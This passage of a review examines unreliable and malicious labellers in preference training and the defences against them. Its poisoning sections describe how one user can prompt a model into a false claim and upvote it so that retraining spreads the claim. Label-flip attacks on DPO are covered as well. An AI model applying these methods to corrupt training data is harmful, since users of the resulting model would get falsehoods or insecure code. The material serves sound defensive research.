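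For filtering to work, the two models must differ enough. If *μ* is 0.98, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 49 times in 50, and a user with an *η* of 0.2 about 30 times. If *μ* is 0.74, the figures are 37 and 27, still a useful difference. When both answers came from the same model, *μ* was 0.5, so everyone was expected to pick each side 25 times, and filtering gave no improvement. The trained model won 59% of comparisons with or without filtering, although removing the users who really were inattentive would have given 67%.

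Because *η* runs from 0 to 1, it can describe careless users but not users who reverse their votes, and the simulations included none who did. The simulated users also behaved as the method's formula assumes, so the experiments show that the algorithm can recover attentiveness if the formula is right, but not that real users behave this way.

### Trust that can be negative

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow a labeller's trust to fall below zero. Their system learns a reward model from people's choices between two examples of a simulated robot's behaviour. It gives each person a trust value, *t*:

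*P*(*prefers a to b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t* × (*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

If *a* has a reward one point higher than *b*, someone with a trust value *t* of 2 chooses *a* 88% of the time. Someone with a *t* of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a *t* of −2 chooses *a* only 12% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together. A consistent liar ends up with negative trust, so their choices push the rewards in the same direction as honest ones. People don't need to judge the same examples.

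Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. This is another form of the label swap, and here the wrong choice would train the robot to do the opposite of what people want. To choose the right sign, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable people outnumber adversarial ones, which Ilagan's method does not require. Their method chose correctly in about 99% of the artificial settings with a reliable majority. It also produced better robot behaviour than earlier methods on four simulated tasks.

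*RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It estimates each annotator's reliability, and if a label is probably wrong, it pushes the model towards the answer the annotator rejected. The paper proves that the estimates converge on the annotators' true reliability, but the proof assumes a model that already matches people's true preferences. In practice, the model learns those preferences from the same labels that the method is judging.

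### Weighting single comparisons

A person may also be reliable on most questions and wrong on a few. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore give each comparison its own weight, *w*. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. The probability of the reported preference is

*w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p*)

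where *p* is the probability, according to the model, that the reported preference is the true one. A weight of 1 trusts the label, 1/2 ignores it and 0 reverses it. All weights start at 1. The method lowers a weight only if the model contradicts the label strongly enough, and a penalty discourages it from doing so too often.

When Luo and colleagues flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels, the win rate of the model trained with their method did not fall as the share of flips grew. It was higher than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The method may have corrected mistakes already in the data, or it may have overruled sincere minority preferences that do not count towards the win rate.

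The same paper proves a limit on what anyone can learn from a single label. Suppose that a label is equally likely to be honest or flipped, and that the system somehow knows the true rewards. If the two answers differ by *d* points, even the best possible test misjudges the label with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*d*))

This equals the chance that an honest person picks the lower-scoring answer: 27% for a difference of one point and 5% for three. Finding every flip among 10,000 comparisons would require differences of about nine points or more. Luo and colleagues' method also starts from a model trained on all the labels as if they were correct. If false labels have already turned that model in the wrong direction, the proof that the method recovers the truth no longer applies.

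### Reliability scores for real annotators

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested reliability weights on real annotators' disagreements instead of planted false labels. They apply Dawid and Skene's model to the votes on each pair of answers, with a tie as a third possible label. Comparisons on which reliable annotators agree then count for more in training. At the setting used in the paper's main comparison, a 5–0 vote among equally reliable annotators gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

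The method improved most results. On a dataset with 227 annotators, it raised the win rate of a model based on Llama 3 on a benchmark of difficult questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. For a model based on Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also treated 29% of the comparisons in this dataset as ties and left them out, compared with 12% under simple voting.

Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with a score below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate, so a low score was poor evidence against an individual. A second dataset did not identify its annotators, so the method treated everyone listed first as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on. The method still improved most results, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from giving contested comparisons less weight rather than from identifying unreliable people.

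### A separate prediction for each user

A system that predicts each person's own opinion can train on a malicious user's labels while reducing their effect on its predictions for everyone else. Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, tested this on Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled by emotion. The simulated attackers marked comments containing certain words, such as "government" or "religion", as purely negative. One model predicted the same labels for everybody. Another, called User-ID, also received a code identifying the person whose labels it was predicting. Ferdinan and Kocoń measured how well each model predicted the labels of genuine users.

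In the first experiment, every comment contained one of the words and half the users were attackers. As the chance that an attacker falsified a given label rose from zero to 50%, the shared model's *R*² fell from 0.25 to 0.14. *R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. The User-ID model's *R*² fell only from 0.28 to 0.27, because the model could link the false labels to the people who gave them.

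The second experiment was less favourable to personalised models. Half the comments contained none of the words, and attackers falsified every label on the other half. Personalised models had no significant advantage over the shared model until 40% of users were attackers. At 50%, User-ID lost its advantage, and only a more elaborate model, which learned a fuller profile of each user and the typical effect of each word, still did significantly better than the shared model.

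This protection suits a personal feed or filter, where each user can receive a different prediction. It is less useful when the system must give everyone the same answer, such as whether a chatbot may send a particular message, because the system would still have to choose whose profile to follow.

### Attackers that do not adapt

The simulated attackers follow rules that the researchers set in advance. Some simulations also supply the evidence against them. *ANML* (2026), which studies learning from contributors with reputation scores, mislabels 30% of the training samples at random by default. In one scenario, the researchers gave most high-quality contributors a reputation between 0.70 and 0.90, and low-quality ones between 0.15 and 0.35. A real attacker could try to earn a good reputation before mislabelling anything.

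An attacker who understood the SafetyMix filters could do the same. Under user removal with a cut-off of 50%, someone with ten messages could flip four labels and avoid removal, provided that the model agreed with the other six. The blended score would also protect an attacker who labelled honestly most of the time. If that attacker had earned the same average as the helper in the earlier example, a false label with an *f* of 0.2 would stay in the training data, though example removal would have removed it. SafetyMix's trolls never try this, because they don't know the filter's rule and don't change their behaviour when it removes their labels.

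## Simulated attacks on language models trained from votes and preferences

SafetyMix measures harm as a rise in the average error rate. Someone who votes on a chatbot's answers may want a much narrower change, such as making it repeat one false statement to other users. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference data, covers attacks that make a model insert chosen content and attacks that make it less aligned in general. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the benchmark showed that a small increase in the share of false preferences can change a model's behaviour disproportionately. But Hillel and colleagues point out that such experiments typically let the attacker write both the question and the answers, which ordinary users cannot do.

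### One user who can only prompt and vote

Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM studied an attacker with no more access than any other user. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model treat the "wag", an invented animal from the African jungle, as real. The attacker wrote prompts that led the model to sometimes describe this animal and sometimes give an ordinary answer, then upvoted the false descriptions and downvoted the ordinary answers. The provider later trained the model on these votes together with everyone else's.

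The researchers simulated that training on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used 2,000 examples, of which 10% were the attacker's and the rest came from a public collection of preference data. The main training method, KTO, learns from single votes by minimising

*loss* = 1 − σ(*f* × *β* × (*r* − *z*))

Here *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. *z* measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point, *β* is a fixed setting, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). Training makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely.

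Before the attack, the model chose the false description over an ordinary one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so between 51% and 65% of the time, with the highest rate on prompts that also contained an ordinary question about wags. Each test question had two options, so random guessing would pick the false description 50% of the time. The votes therefore moved the model from almost always rejecting the false description to choosing it about as often as chance or somewhat more. With invented financial news, the figure reached 86.7%.

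Open questions, where the model writes its own answer, changed much less. A poster by Hillel and colleagues reports that the model repeated the falsehood in 11% of answers about the invented animal and 8% of answers about the false news, even with a large amount of training data. When the researchers placed false answers directly in the training data, the model repeated them in reply to 93% of open questions. An attacker who cannot write the answers is therefore at a serious disadvantage, though a falsehood in one answer out of nine would still reach many people. The attack also led the model to write insecure code after a few hundred poisoned votes.

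### Why the votes spread beyond the attacker's prompts

An attacker's vote has the most effect when the model is undecided. If the model never gives the false answer, there is nothing to vote up, and if it always gives it, a vote can hardly make it more likely. For a choice between two answers, where the false one has probability *p*, the average push from each vote is proportional to

*p* × (1 − *p*)

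This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. Hillel and colleagues' prompts came close to the ideal. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and Zephyr 68%.

Training on those peculiar prompts can also change how the model responds to other prompts, because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for both. A sentence that becomes more likely in one context therefore tends to become more likely in related ones. Including an ordinary question in the prompt strengthens this effect, because the model then learns to favour the false answer when that question is present.

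Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data. The effect grew with the number of poisoned votes, and was still measurable with a few hundred when there was orders of magnitude more ordinary data. Ordinary data even seemed to help the false statement spread to new contexts. They connect this with a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the data.

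The dilution is probably weak because honest users never vote on wags, an invented animal, so none of their votes contradict the attacker's. An attacker who targeted a fact that thousands of people ask about would have to outweigh honest votes on the same question.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers train on pairs of answers instead of single votes, often with DPO. Instead of training a separate reward model, DPO takes an answer's reward to be

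*r*(*answer*) = *β* × log(*new probability* / *old probability*)

It puts these rewards into the usual formula for paired choices and adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences likely. Suppose *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the other. The difference in reward is then log 4, so the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 80%.

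That 80% would be the same whether the preferred answer rose from 20% to 40% or from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. A model can therefore learn a false preference thoroughly and still rarely write the false answer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports such a case, in which attackers poisoned 10% of the pairs to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the attackers' answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

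KTO also works with changes in probability, so the same mechanism may explain part of the gap between 65% on two-option questions and 11% on open ones. The 2026 workshop version of the vote study by Hillel and colleagues reports that the attack also works with DPO.

### How many false preferences an attacker needs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematical analysis of an attacker who knows everything about the system. The attacker adds invented comparisons to honest ones to bring the whole model close to a chosen target. The analysis covers simple models that score answers by a weighted sum of known features.

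For RLHF, the paper proves that a certain number of false comparisons is enough. When each comparison concerns single answers to one prompt, that number is

(*λ* × *W*² + 2 × *m* × *W*) / 0.28

where *W* is the size of the reward weights that would produce the target and *λ* is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If *W* is 1 and *m* is large, the formula gives about seven false comparisons for every honest one. An attack of that size is certain to work, but a much smaller one might too.

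For DPO, there is also a minimum. The attacker needs at least about

(*λ* / 0.28) × (*D* − *t*)² − *m*

false comparisons, where *D* is the distance from the starting model to the target and *t* is the miss that the attacker will tolerate. With *λ* = 1, *D* = 10, a negligible *t* and no honest data, this comes to about 360, and doubling the distance quadruples it. The formula subtracts the honest comparisons because they might happen to favour the target already. With 1,000 of them, the minimum falls below zero and gives no protection at all.

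Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. They compare the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to attack DPO with a number sufficient to attack RLHF, so the comparison becomes uninformative when there is a lot of honest data.

An attacker who can only flip labels already in the data can't invent convenient comparisons. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that when a simple model of the same kind is trained with DPO, the attacker can work out the effect of every possible flip before training starts, which makes the attack easier. This is possible because flipping a label changes its pull on the model by the same amount, whatever the model currently predicts. Suppose the model gives a recorded preference a probability of 90%.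 The correct label pulls the model towards that preference with a strength of only 0.1, since there is little left to learn, while the flipped label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.9. At a probability of 50%, both strengths are 0.5. The flip shifts the pull by 1 in both cases.

What remains is to find a set of flips whose combined pull cancels that of the honest labels. Let *G* be the pull of the honest labels away from the attacker's target, and *ε* the imbalance that the attacker accepts. No flip can shift the pull by more than 2*β*, so the number of flips, *K*, must be at least

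(*G* − *ε*) / (2*β*)

Flips that pull in different directions partly waste their strength, which gives a stricter limit. No attack with *K* flips can succeed if

(*G* − *ε*)² > *B*² × (*K* + *μ* × *K* × (*K* − 1))

where *B* is the strongest shift from any one flip and *μ* is the greatest similarity in direction between any two, from 0 to 1. If *B* is 1 and *G* − *ε* is 10, the attacker needs at least 100 flips when *μ* is 0, 28 when it is 0.1, and 10 when it is 1. Varied comparisons are therefore harder to exploit than repetitive ones, although a single pair of near-duplicates is enough to bring *μ* close to 1 and weaken the guarantee.

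Yang and colleagues tested their methods on comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. In one test with 50 comparisons, a greedy search found the right seven labels to flip in about a tenth of a millisecond. The retrained model was about 19 times closer to the attacker's target than to the honestly trained model. However, the researchers had chosen the seven flips first and derived the target from them, so they knew a solution existed. Their attacker can also see the whole dataset and flip any label, which makes it more like a corrupt employee or an intruder than a user.

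These counts are not comparable with the few hundred votes in Hillel and colleagues' study. The theoretical counts are for moving a model's whole behaviour to a chosen target, whereas the voter in the study wants to change only one belief.

### When training never ends

Providers retrain repeatedly, which gives an attacker repeated chances. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied systems that learn from one batch of data after another. The theory is general and doesn't deal with preference data in particular. It covers methods that fit each new batch while penalising distance from the previous model:

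*new model* = the model that minimises (*error on the new batch* + ½ × *weighted squared distance from the previous model*)

When a system learns a single number by averaging its batches, an attack causes lasting error only if it continues. Suppose the honest value is 0 and an attacker shifts every fifth batch by 1. The average settles at 0.2 and stays there. If the attacker shifts only five batches in total, the error after 1,000 batches is 0.005 and still falling.

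Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed share of batches in a consistent direction, there are cases in which no method in this family can guarantee that the model converges on the right answer. This is because the poisoned batches look statistically like a real change in the data, so a defence strict enough to ignore them would also ignore users who had changed their minds. The guarantee also fails when the attacker adds random noise to a fixed share of batches and the permitted amount of noise keeps growing. Someone who votes for the same falsehood before every retraining round is carrying out the first kind of attack, which is the harder case.

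Guarantees are possible against two weaker attackers. The first adds bounded noise that averages out to zero, which the system can handle by relying less on the features most sensitive to it. The second can make batches arbitrarily extreme but poisons only a fixed number of them. Against this attacker, Hu and Duan propose checking how far each batch moves the model. A large jump may come from a poisoned batch or from an honest batch that is undoing earlier damage, so their check combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of all but the latest two batches. The system rejects any batch that fails the check.

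### Losses built to withstand flipped labels

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, turned the property behind their attack into a defence. If anyone can compute the effect of each possible flip in advance, so can the defender. Their method, Trim-K, doesn't try to work out which labels are false:

1. Describe every answer by a list of numbers, its features.
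2. Give each comparison a score, *β* times the distance between the features of its two answers. Flipping the label leaves this score unchanged.
3. Remove the *K* comparisons with the highest scores, where *K* is the largest number of flips the defender expects.
4. Train on the rest with ordinary DPO.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all the comparisons but gives the high-scoring ones less weight. The comparison at rank *i*, for ranks up to *K*, receives the weight

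exp(−(*K* + 1 − *i*) / *τ*)

In the main experiment, where *K* = 48,000 and *τ* = 20,000, the top comparison has a weight of 0.09, the middle one 0.30, and the last almost 1.

Neither method assesses individual labellers or needs checked answers, but the defender has to trust the features and the estimate of *K*. If there are more than *K* flips, the guarantee no longer holds, and if there are fewer, the method discards or discounts more honest data than necessary.

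The guarantee limits the error in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model. For *N* comparisons it is

*error* ≤ (*K* × *δ* + *S*) / *N* + *K* × *δ* / (*N* − *K*)

where *S* is the sum of the scores removed and *δ* is the highest score left. The first part is the cost of losing honest data and the second is the effect of any flips that remain. Suppose the method removes 100 of 1,000 comparisons, with an average score of 1.5, and the highest remaining score is 1.2. The cost is at most 0.27 and the surviving attack at most 0.13, or 0.40 in total. But 100 flips can shift the gradient of undefended DPO by at most *S* / *N*, which is 0.15. The formula for Trim-K always contains this same term, so it can never prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not rank the methods, and the case for trimming has to come from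 experiments.

Their main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford data and flipped 30% of them, which they call a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They tried random flips, flips of the 48,000 highest-scoring comparisons, and a targeted attack that used their earlier algorithm to push the model in the opposite direction from honest training. The table gives each model's distance from one trained on the correct labels, where zero means identical. For the column without flips, they gave the defences the correct number of flips, zero.

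| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

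Noise-corrected DPO, an older method by Chowdhury and colleagues, assumes that every label has the same chance, *q*, of being flipped. It replaces the usual loss with

((1 − *q*) × *loss if the label is right* − *q* × *loss if it is wrong*) / (1 − 2*q*)

which equals the correct loss on average if the flips really are random. It was the best method against random flips, yet under the targeted attack it left the model almost four times as far from honest training as no defence did. A correction for honest error can thus make deliberate lying more harmful.

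Trim-K did very well against flips of the highest-scoring comparisons, which are exactly the ones it removes. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them. Because it also removed honest comparisons, the result was slightly worse than with no defence.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model helped much more. The penalty alone reduced the distance under the targeted attack from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. WDPO, an earlier method designed for data whose make-up changes, did better still. On clean data, however, WDPO ended up 0.096 away from ordinary training and the penalised methods 0.069. Trimming alone stayed closer. When the defender expected 48,000 flips and there were none, the distance was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

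Whether the penalty helps depends on the size of the attack. In smaller tests with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, the penalised methods beat ordinary DPO when the targeted attack flipped 20% or 30% of labels. At 5%, they all ended up further from the result of honest training than ordinary DPO did. On the Stanford data, the distances at 5% were 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 without it (on a different scale from the table).

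### Capping each user's influence

A provider can also limit how many votes from one user enter each training round. Unlike the user-level filters tested on SafetyMix, this cap does not require judging who is honest. Like the median rule for strategic labellers, it limits a saboteur's influence but does not change their motive.

Neither Hillel's team nor Yang's tested a cap, but their results indicate what it would do. The attacker in the main vote experiment supplied about 200 of the 2,000 examples. With a cap of five votes per round, that attacker would need 40 accounts, or 40 rounds if the effect accumulates. Yang and colleagues' minimum for label flips translates in the same way. With a cap of *c* labels per account, the attacker needs at least

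(*G* − *ε*) / (2*β* × *c*)

accounts. A cap therefore protects a system only as well as its identity checks do.

Capping the number of votes per user penalizes enthusiastic honest users. Suppose 900 users cast two votes each and 100 cast 82 each, for a total of 10,000. A cap of five would leave 2,300 votes and discard the other 77%. The provider could instead keep every vote but weight each heavy user's votes so that together they count as five. This would preserve the variety of questions those users rated, but their opinions would still have less influence than without a cap.

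### Rejecting updates that fail a trusted test

Another safeguard is to train on a new batch of votes, test the model on questions with reliable answers, and discard the batch if the score drops. This check can miss false statements on a particular subject. When Hillel and colleagues planted the false statements directly in the training data, the model came to choose them 97% of the time, but its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, which would not have looked unusual to a provider. The test has to include questions on the subject under attack, and a provider can't cover every subject an attacker might choose.

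A strict threshold would also reject many harmless batches. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 63% by about 1.5 percentage points. If the provider rejected a batch whenever the score fell, it would reject roughly half of the batches that had no real effect. A looser threshold would keep more honest votes but miss smaller attacks.

In their defence paper, Yang and colleagues also tested how well a trusted reference model could guide the choice of *K*. They flipped 20% of the labels and chose the setting that brought the model closest to an honestly trained one on 500 held-out comparisons. This picked the best available setting in 31 of 36 cases. But a real defender who already had a model trained on the correct labels could simply use that model.

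### Screening prompts that dictate the answer

In the vote attack, the prompt contains the false statement, so the model's response largely repeats the user's own text. A provider could filter out votes on such responses before training. Hillel and colleagues did not test this, but they tried several wordings of the prompt and found little difference in how well the attack worked. A filter that looked for one known phrasing would therefore be easy to evade, and a better one would measure how much of the response comes from the prompt.

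That rule would have caught the prompts in the study, but it would also remove many honest votes. People who ask a chatbot to correct a letter or shorten an article expect it to reuse their words, and their votes are useful evidence of how well it did. If the provider could distinguish questions of style from questions of fact, it could keep those votes for judging style and exclude them only from training on factual questions. An attacker might also get the model to produce a false statement less directly, though this would take more attempts.

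### From small models to deployed chatbots

The vote study used GPT-5 only in the prompting stage. The results show that a large model will produce false statements on request often enough to give an attacker something to vote for. Hillel and colleagues trained only models with 7 billion parameters, so the study does not show how training on the votes would affect a model as large as GPT-5. The training tests covered two invented entities, four news headlines and one coding flaw.

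The difficulty of attacking a larger system depends largely on whether the attacker needs a certain share of the votes or a certain number. If a provider trains on a million votes and an attacker needs 10% of them, the attack takes 100,000 false votes, too many for one person. If 200 are enough whatever the total, one patient user could cast them all. Hillel and colleagues' sweep supports the second possibility for subjects that nobody else votes on. It is weaker evidence about popular subjects, where honest votes increase as the total grows.

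The defence results are further from practice. The model in Yang and colleagues' main experiment consists of 384 numbers and chooses among existing answers rather than writing its own. They also tried a neural network with only eight hidden units, for which their proofs do not hold. Under a targeted attack on 30% of labels, trimming alone again did worse than no defence (0.297 against 0.213), and trimming with the penalty again did better (0.115).

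Hillel and colleagues also note that commercial providers may already filter votes in ways that stop the attack, but outsiders cannot check this. They contacted the major providers to support work on defences. A provider could test its own exposure by adding a few hundred false votes to a copy of its real training data and asking the resulting model open questions. It would need to repeat the test with a subject its users often vote on, since the published experiments provide the least evidence about that case.

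## Studies of real labellers and the cost of false alarms

The simulations of skeptical learning assumed that students would tell the truth when challenged. In a trial published in 2025, Bontempelli and colleagues challenged real students at the University of Trento.

### Challenging real students

The trial collected data for four weeks from 58 of the 77 students who installed the app. In the first week, the app asked every half hour where the student was and accepted every answer. For the next two weeks, it kept asking and challenged suspicious answers together at 7 pm each day to avoid interrupting students throughout the day. In the last week, it only listed its predictions for the past 24 hours and asked students to select the wrong ones.

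On most days, students left more than half of the challenges unanswered, because their phones were offline or they didn't reply in time. When they did reply, they confirmed their first label about 60% of the time, accepted the system's prediction 25% of the time and gave some other location 15% of the time. If their final answers were correct, the first label was wrong in 40% of the answered challenges and the other 60% were false alarms.

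The challenges did not improve the predictions. On average, the system's F1 score matched that of a version that never challenged anyone. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that there was little to correct, since most students labelled consistently, perhaps because the trial was short and asked only one question. Many sensor readings were also missing, which weakened the predictions. The researchers concede that some students may have rejected predictions because the challenges frustrated them.

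The trial cannot separate these explanations, partly because it scored the predictions against the students' own labels. If a student insisted on a false label, a model that learned it would score well. Students may also have misremembered, since they had to recall in the evening where they had been that morning.

The system's results looked better in the last week, when students rated 76% of its predictions as correct on average. But the quickest way to complete the list was to select nothing, which counted every prediction as correct. Most labels were also some kind of "home", which is easy to predict. The students all came from one department, and by the last week only 37 were still sending sensor data. Nothing suggests that any of them lied, so the trial mostly shows how honest people respond when a system challenges their labels.

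### Three scores for finding spammers

Paid labelling offers better evidence about bad faith, because some projects identify spammers by means other than their labels. But Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that still included the answers of known spammers. One is the set of chatbot conversations described earlier, with 19 spammers among 123 raters. The other is a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of the work on a seven-point scale.

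The researchers used these datasets to compare three ways of scoring labellers. The first, MACE, assumes that a labeller either gives the correct answer or spams. The probability that someone gives answer *a* is

*θ* × (1 if *a* is correct, otherwise 0) + (1 − *θ*) × *h*(*a*)

where *θ* is the labeller's competence and *h*(*a*) is how often they choose *a* when spamming. Someone with a competence of 0.6 who says "safe" in 90% of their spam answers would call an unsafe conversation safe 36% of the time. Like Dawid and Skene's method, MACE estimates these numbers and the correct answers together.

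CrowdTruth multiplies two measures of a labeller's agreement, one with the other labellers and one with the combined answer. It gives disagreement less weight on items that divide people.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

*kappa* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

If two people each call 80% of conversations safe, they would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A labeller's score is their average kappa with everyone else.

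Each method removes the labellers with the lowest scores. Fleisig and colleagues measured the share of people each method correctly classified as spammers or honest. Removing nobody classifies 85% of people correctly in the chatbot data and 81% in the survey, because most people are honest. A method can beat this baseline only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. In the survey, no method beat the baseline at any cut-off, so at least half of the people each one removed were honest. In the chatbot data, MACE and kappa beat it only when they removed fewer than 10% of labellers, and they did best when they removed 2% to 4%, or three to five people.

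### Why real spammers are hard to see

To find out why the scores did so badly, Fleisig and colleagues measured the entropy of each person's answers, which is zero if someone always gives the same answer and highest if they use every answer equally often. Most spammers had entropy within the range of honest labellers, but the few who kept repeating one answer had unusually low entropy. Someone who reads 350 different conversations has reasons to vary their answers, so repeated answers may come from someone in a hurry.

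The other spammers may have looked normal for several reasons. Honest answers to questions of opinion vary so much that careless ones may not look unusual. Some spammers may have read part of the material. Some may not have been spammers at all. The projects identified them through attention checks, other data and manual review, and people can fail an attention check for innocent reasons. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some of these classifications may be wrong.

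MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa all did better than removing nobody when artificial spammers answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa never did better than removing nobody. MACE identified these spammers perfectly in the chatbot data but failed in the survey, where many questions had the same most common answer, so spammers who repeated it looked competent. The SafetyMix filters' good results against "lazy" trolls, who label at random, may therefore not carry over to real spammers.

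Other survey research also suggests that careless answers follow patterns. In *More than just noise*, a study of 1,112 people, one item told respondents to select "Neutral". Of the 126 who selected something else, 122 chose "Agree" or "Strongly Agree". They seem to have agreed without reading the item, rather than clicking at random.

### What removal does to the remaining labels

The filters also changed the apparent opinion of the group. Fleisig and colleagues compared the average label after filtering with the average among all non-spammers. Once a method removed more than about 5% of labellers, the two averages moved apart, because the methods tend to remove people whose answers are far from the average. Suppose 100 honest people rate a conversation and 30 find it unsafe. If a filter removes ten of those 30 for disagreeing with the majority, the share who find it unsafe falls from 30%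 to 22%.

Staying below 5% limits this damage but leaves most of the spam in place. It allows removing about six people from the chatbot data and ten from the survey. Even if all of them were spammers, 13 of the 19 spammers in the chatbot data and 30 of the 40 in the survey would remain.

A fixed cut-off can miss bad-faith workers and may remove sincere ones. *Brexit Means Brexit* removed workers who matched the majority less than 25% of the time. Posts could be for Brexit, against it or neither, so someone who clicked at random would match about a third of the time and usually avoid removal. Most posts were "neither", so someone who always chose that label would match even more often. The rule mainly catches people who keep choosing the rarer labels, which could include a sincere reader who sees opinions in posts that others label "neither".

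The same project had hired only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and at least 98% of their past work approved, but spammers still got in. According to the paper, many employers avoid rejecting bad work because workers may retaliate with bad reviews, so even people who cheat keep high approval ratings.

Checking how people did the work can be more informative than checking whether they agree. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a project in which workers had to explain each label in a sentence or so. The researchers read every submission and rejected 1,163 of 2,363, mainly because the explanation was meaningless or obviously copied. Workers spent an average of 2 minutes 20 seconds on each submission overall and 3 minutes on the approved ones, which implies about 1 minute 40 seconds on the rejected ones.

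Checking workers' written explanations can catch a spammer whose label happens to be right and spare a dissenter who gives a reason. But it is slow, and an honest worker who explains themselves badly may lose pay. Workers could also have a chatbot write their explanations. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage this, but a saboteur could still type out a plausible reason for a false label.

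### People instructed to answer carelessly

Survey researchers have removed most of the doubt about intent by telling some people to answer carelessly, although the answers were not labels used to train a model. In *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021) gave 605 people a 60-statement personality questionnaire, asking 361 to answer carefully and 244 to finish quickly without reading properly. They then tested several detection methods on these answers and on simulated ones.

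One standard method flags people whose combination of answers is far from the average. It detected all the simulated respondents who answered at random, but only 18% of the real careless ones. The most successful method combined many small decision trees and used response times as well as answers. In a test group of 180 people, 18 of whom were careless, it detected about 11 of the careless respondents but also flagged about 47 of the 162 careful ones, so 81% of the people it flagged were careful. When the same method was tested on simulated respondents without response times, only 10% to 26% of those it flagged were careful. Schroeders and colleagues conclude that real careless answers are much more erratic than simulations assume.

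*Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with people who were trying to avoid detection. In the first of its five experiments, 357 military conscripts watched a video of an actor playing a candidate for promotion, then rated his personality. Each conscript received 10 Swiss francs. The researchers asked one group to answer honestly and another to finish as fast as possible without getting caught. A third group answered the first two thirds honestly and the rest carelessly.

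A combination of signs, such as speed and contradictory answers to similar questions, caught 73% of the fully careless group while wrongly flagging 5% of the careful group. Three absurd statements, such as "I have never used a computer", caught only 47% at the same rate of false alarms. In the group that was careless only at the end, the combination caught 69% and the absurd statements caught 35%. The researchers tuned the combination on the same conscripts they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new people.

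The task may explain part of the difference from the earlier study. All the conscripts rated the same actor, who was playing a character with clear traits, so careful answers should have been similar. When people describe their own personalities, honest answers differ much more, so a careless one is harder to spot.

Even a detector that matched the conscript results would raise many false alarms where bad faith is rare. Suppose a system catches 73% of bad labellers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 users, 100 of them bad, it would flag 73 bad users and 45 honest ones. If only ten were bad, it would flag about seven bad users and 50 honest ones. A service with few saboteurs should therefore not punish users on the basis of a flag alone.

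Trick questions also produce false alarms. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* reports Curran and Hauser's finding that some people give the "wrong" answer to these questions even after reading them aloud, so failing one doesn't prove that someone wasn't paying attention.

### People who change their behaviour to teach a system

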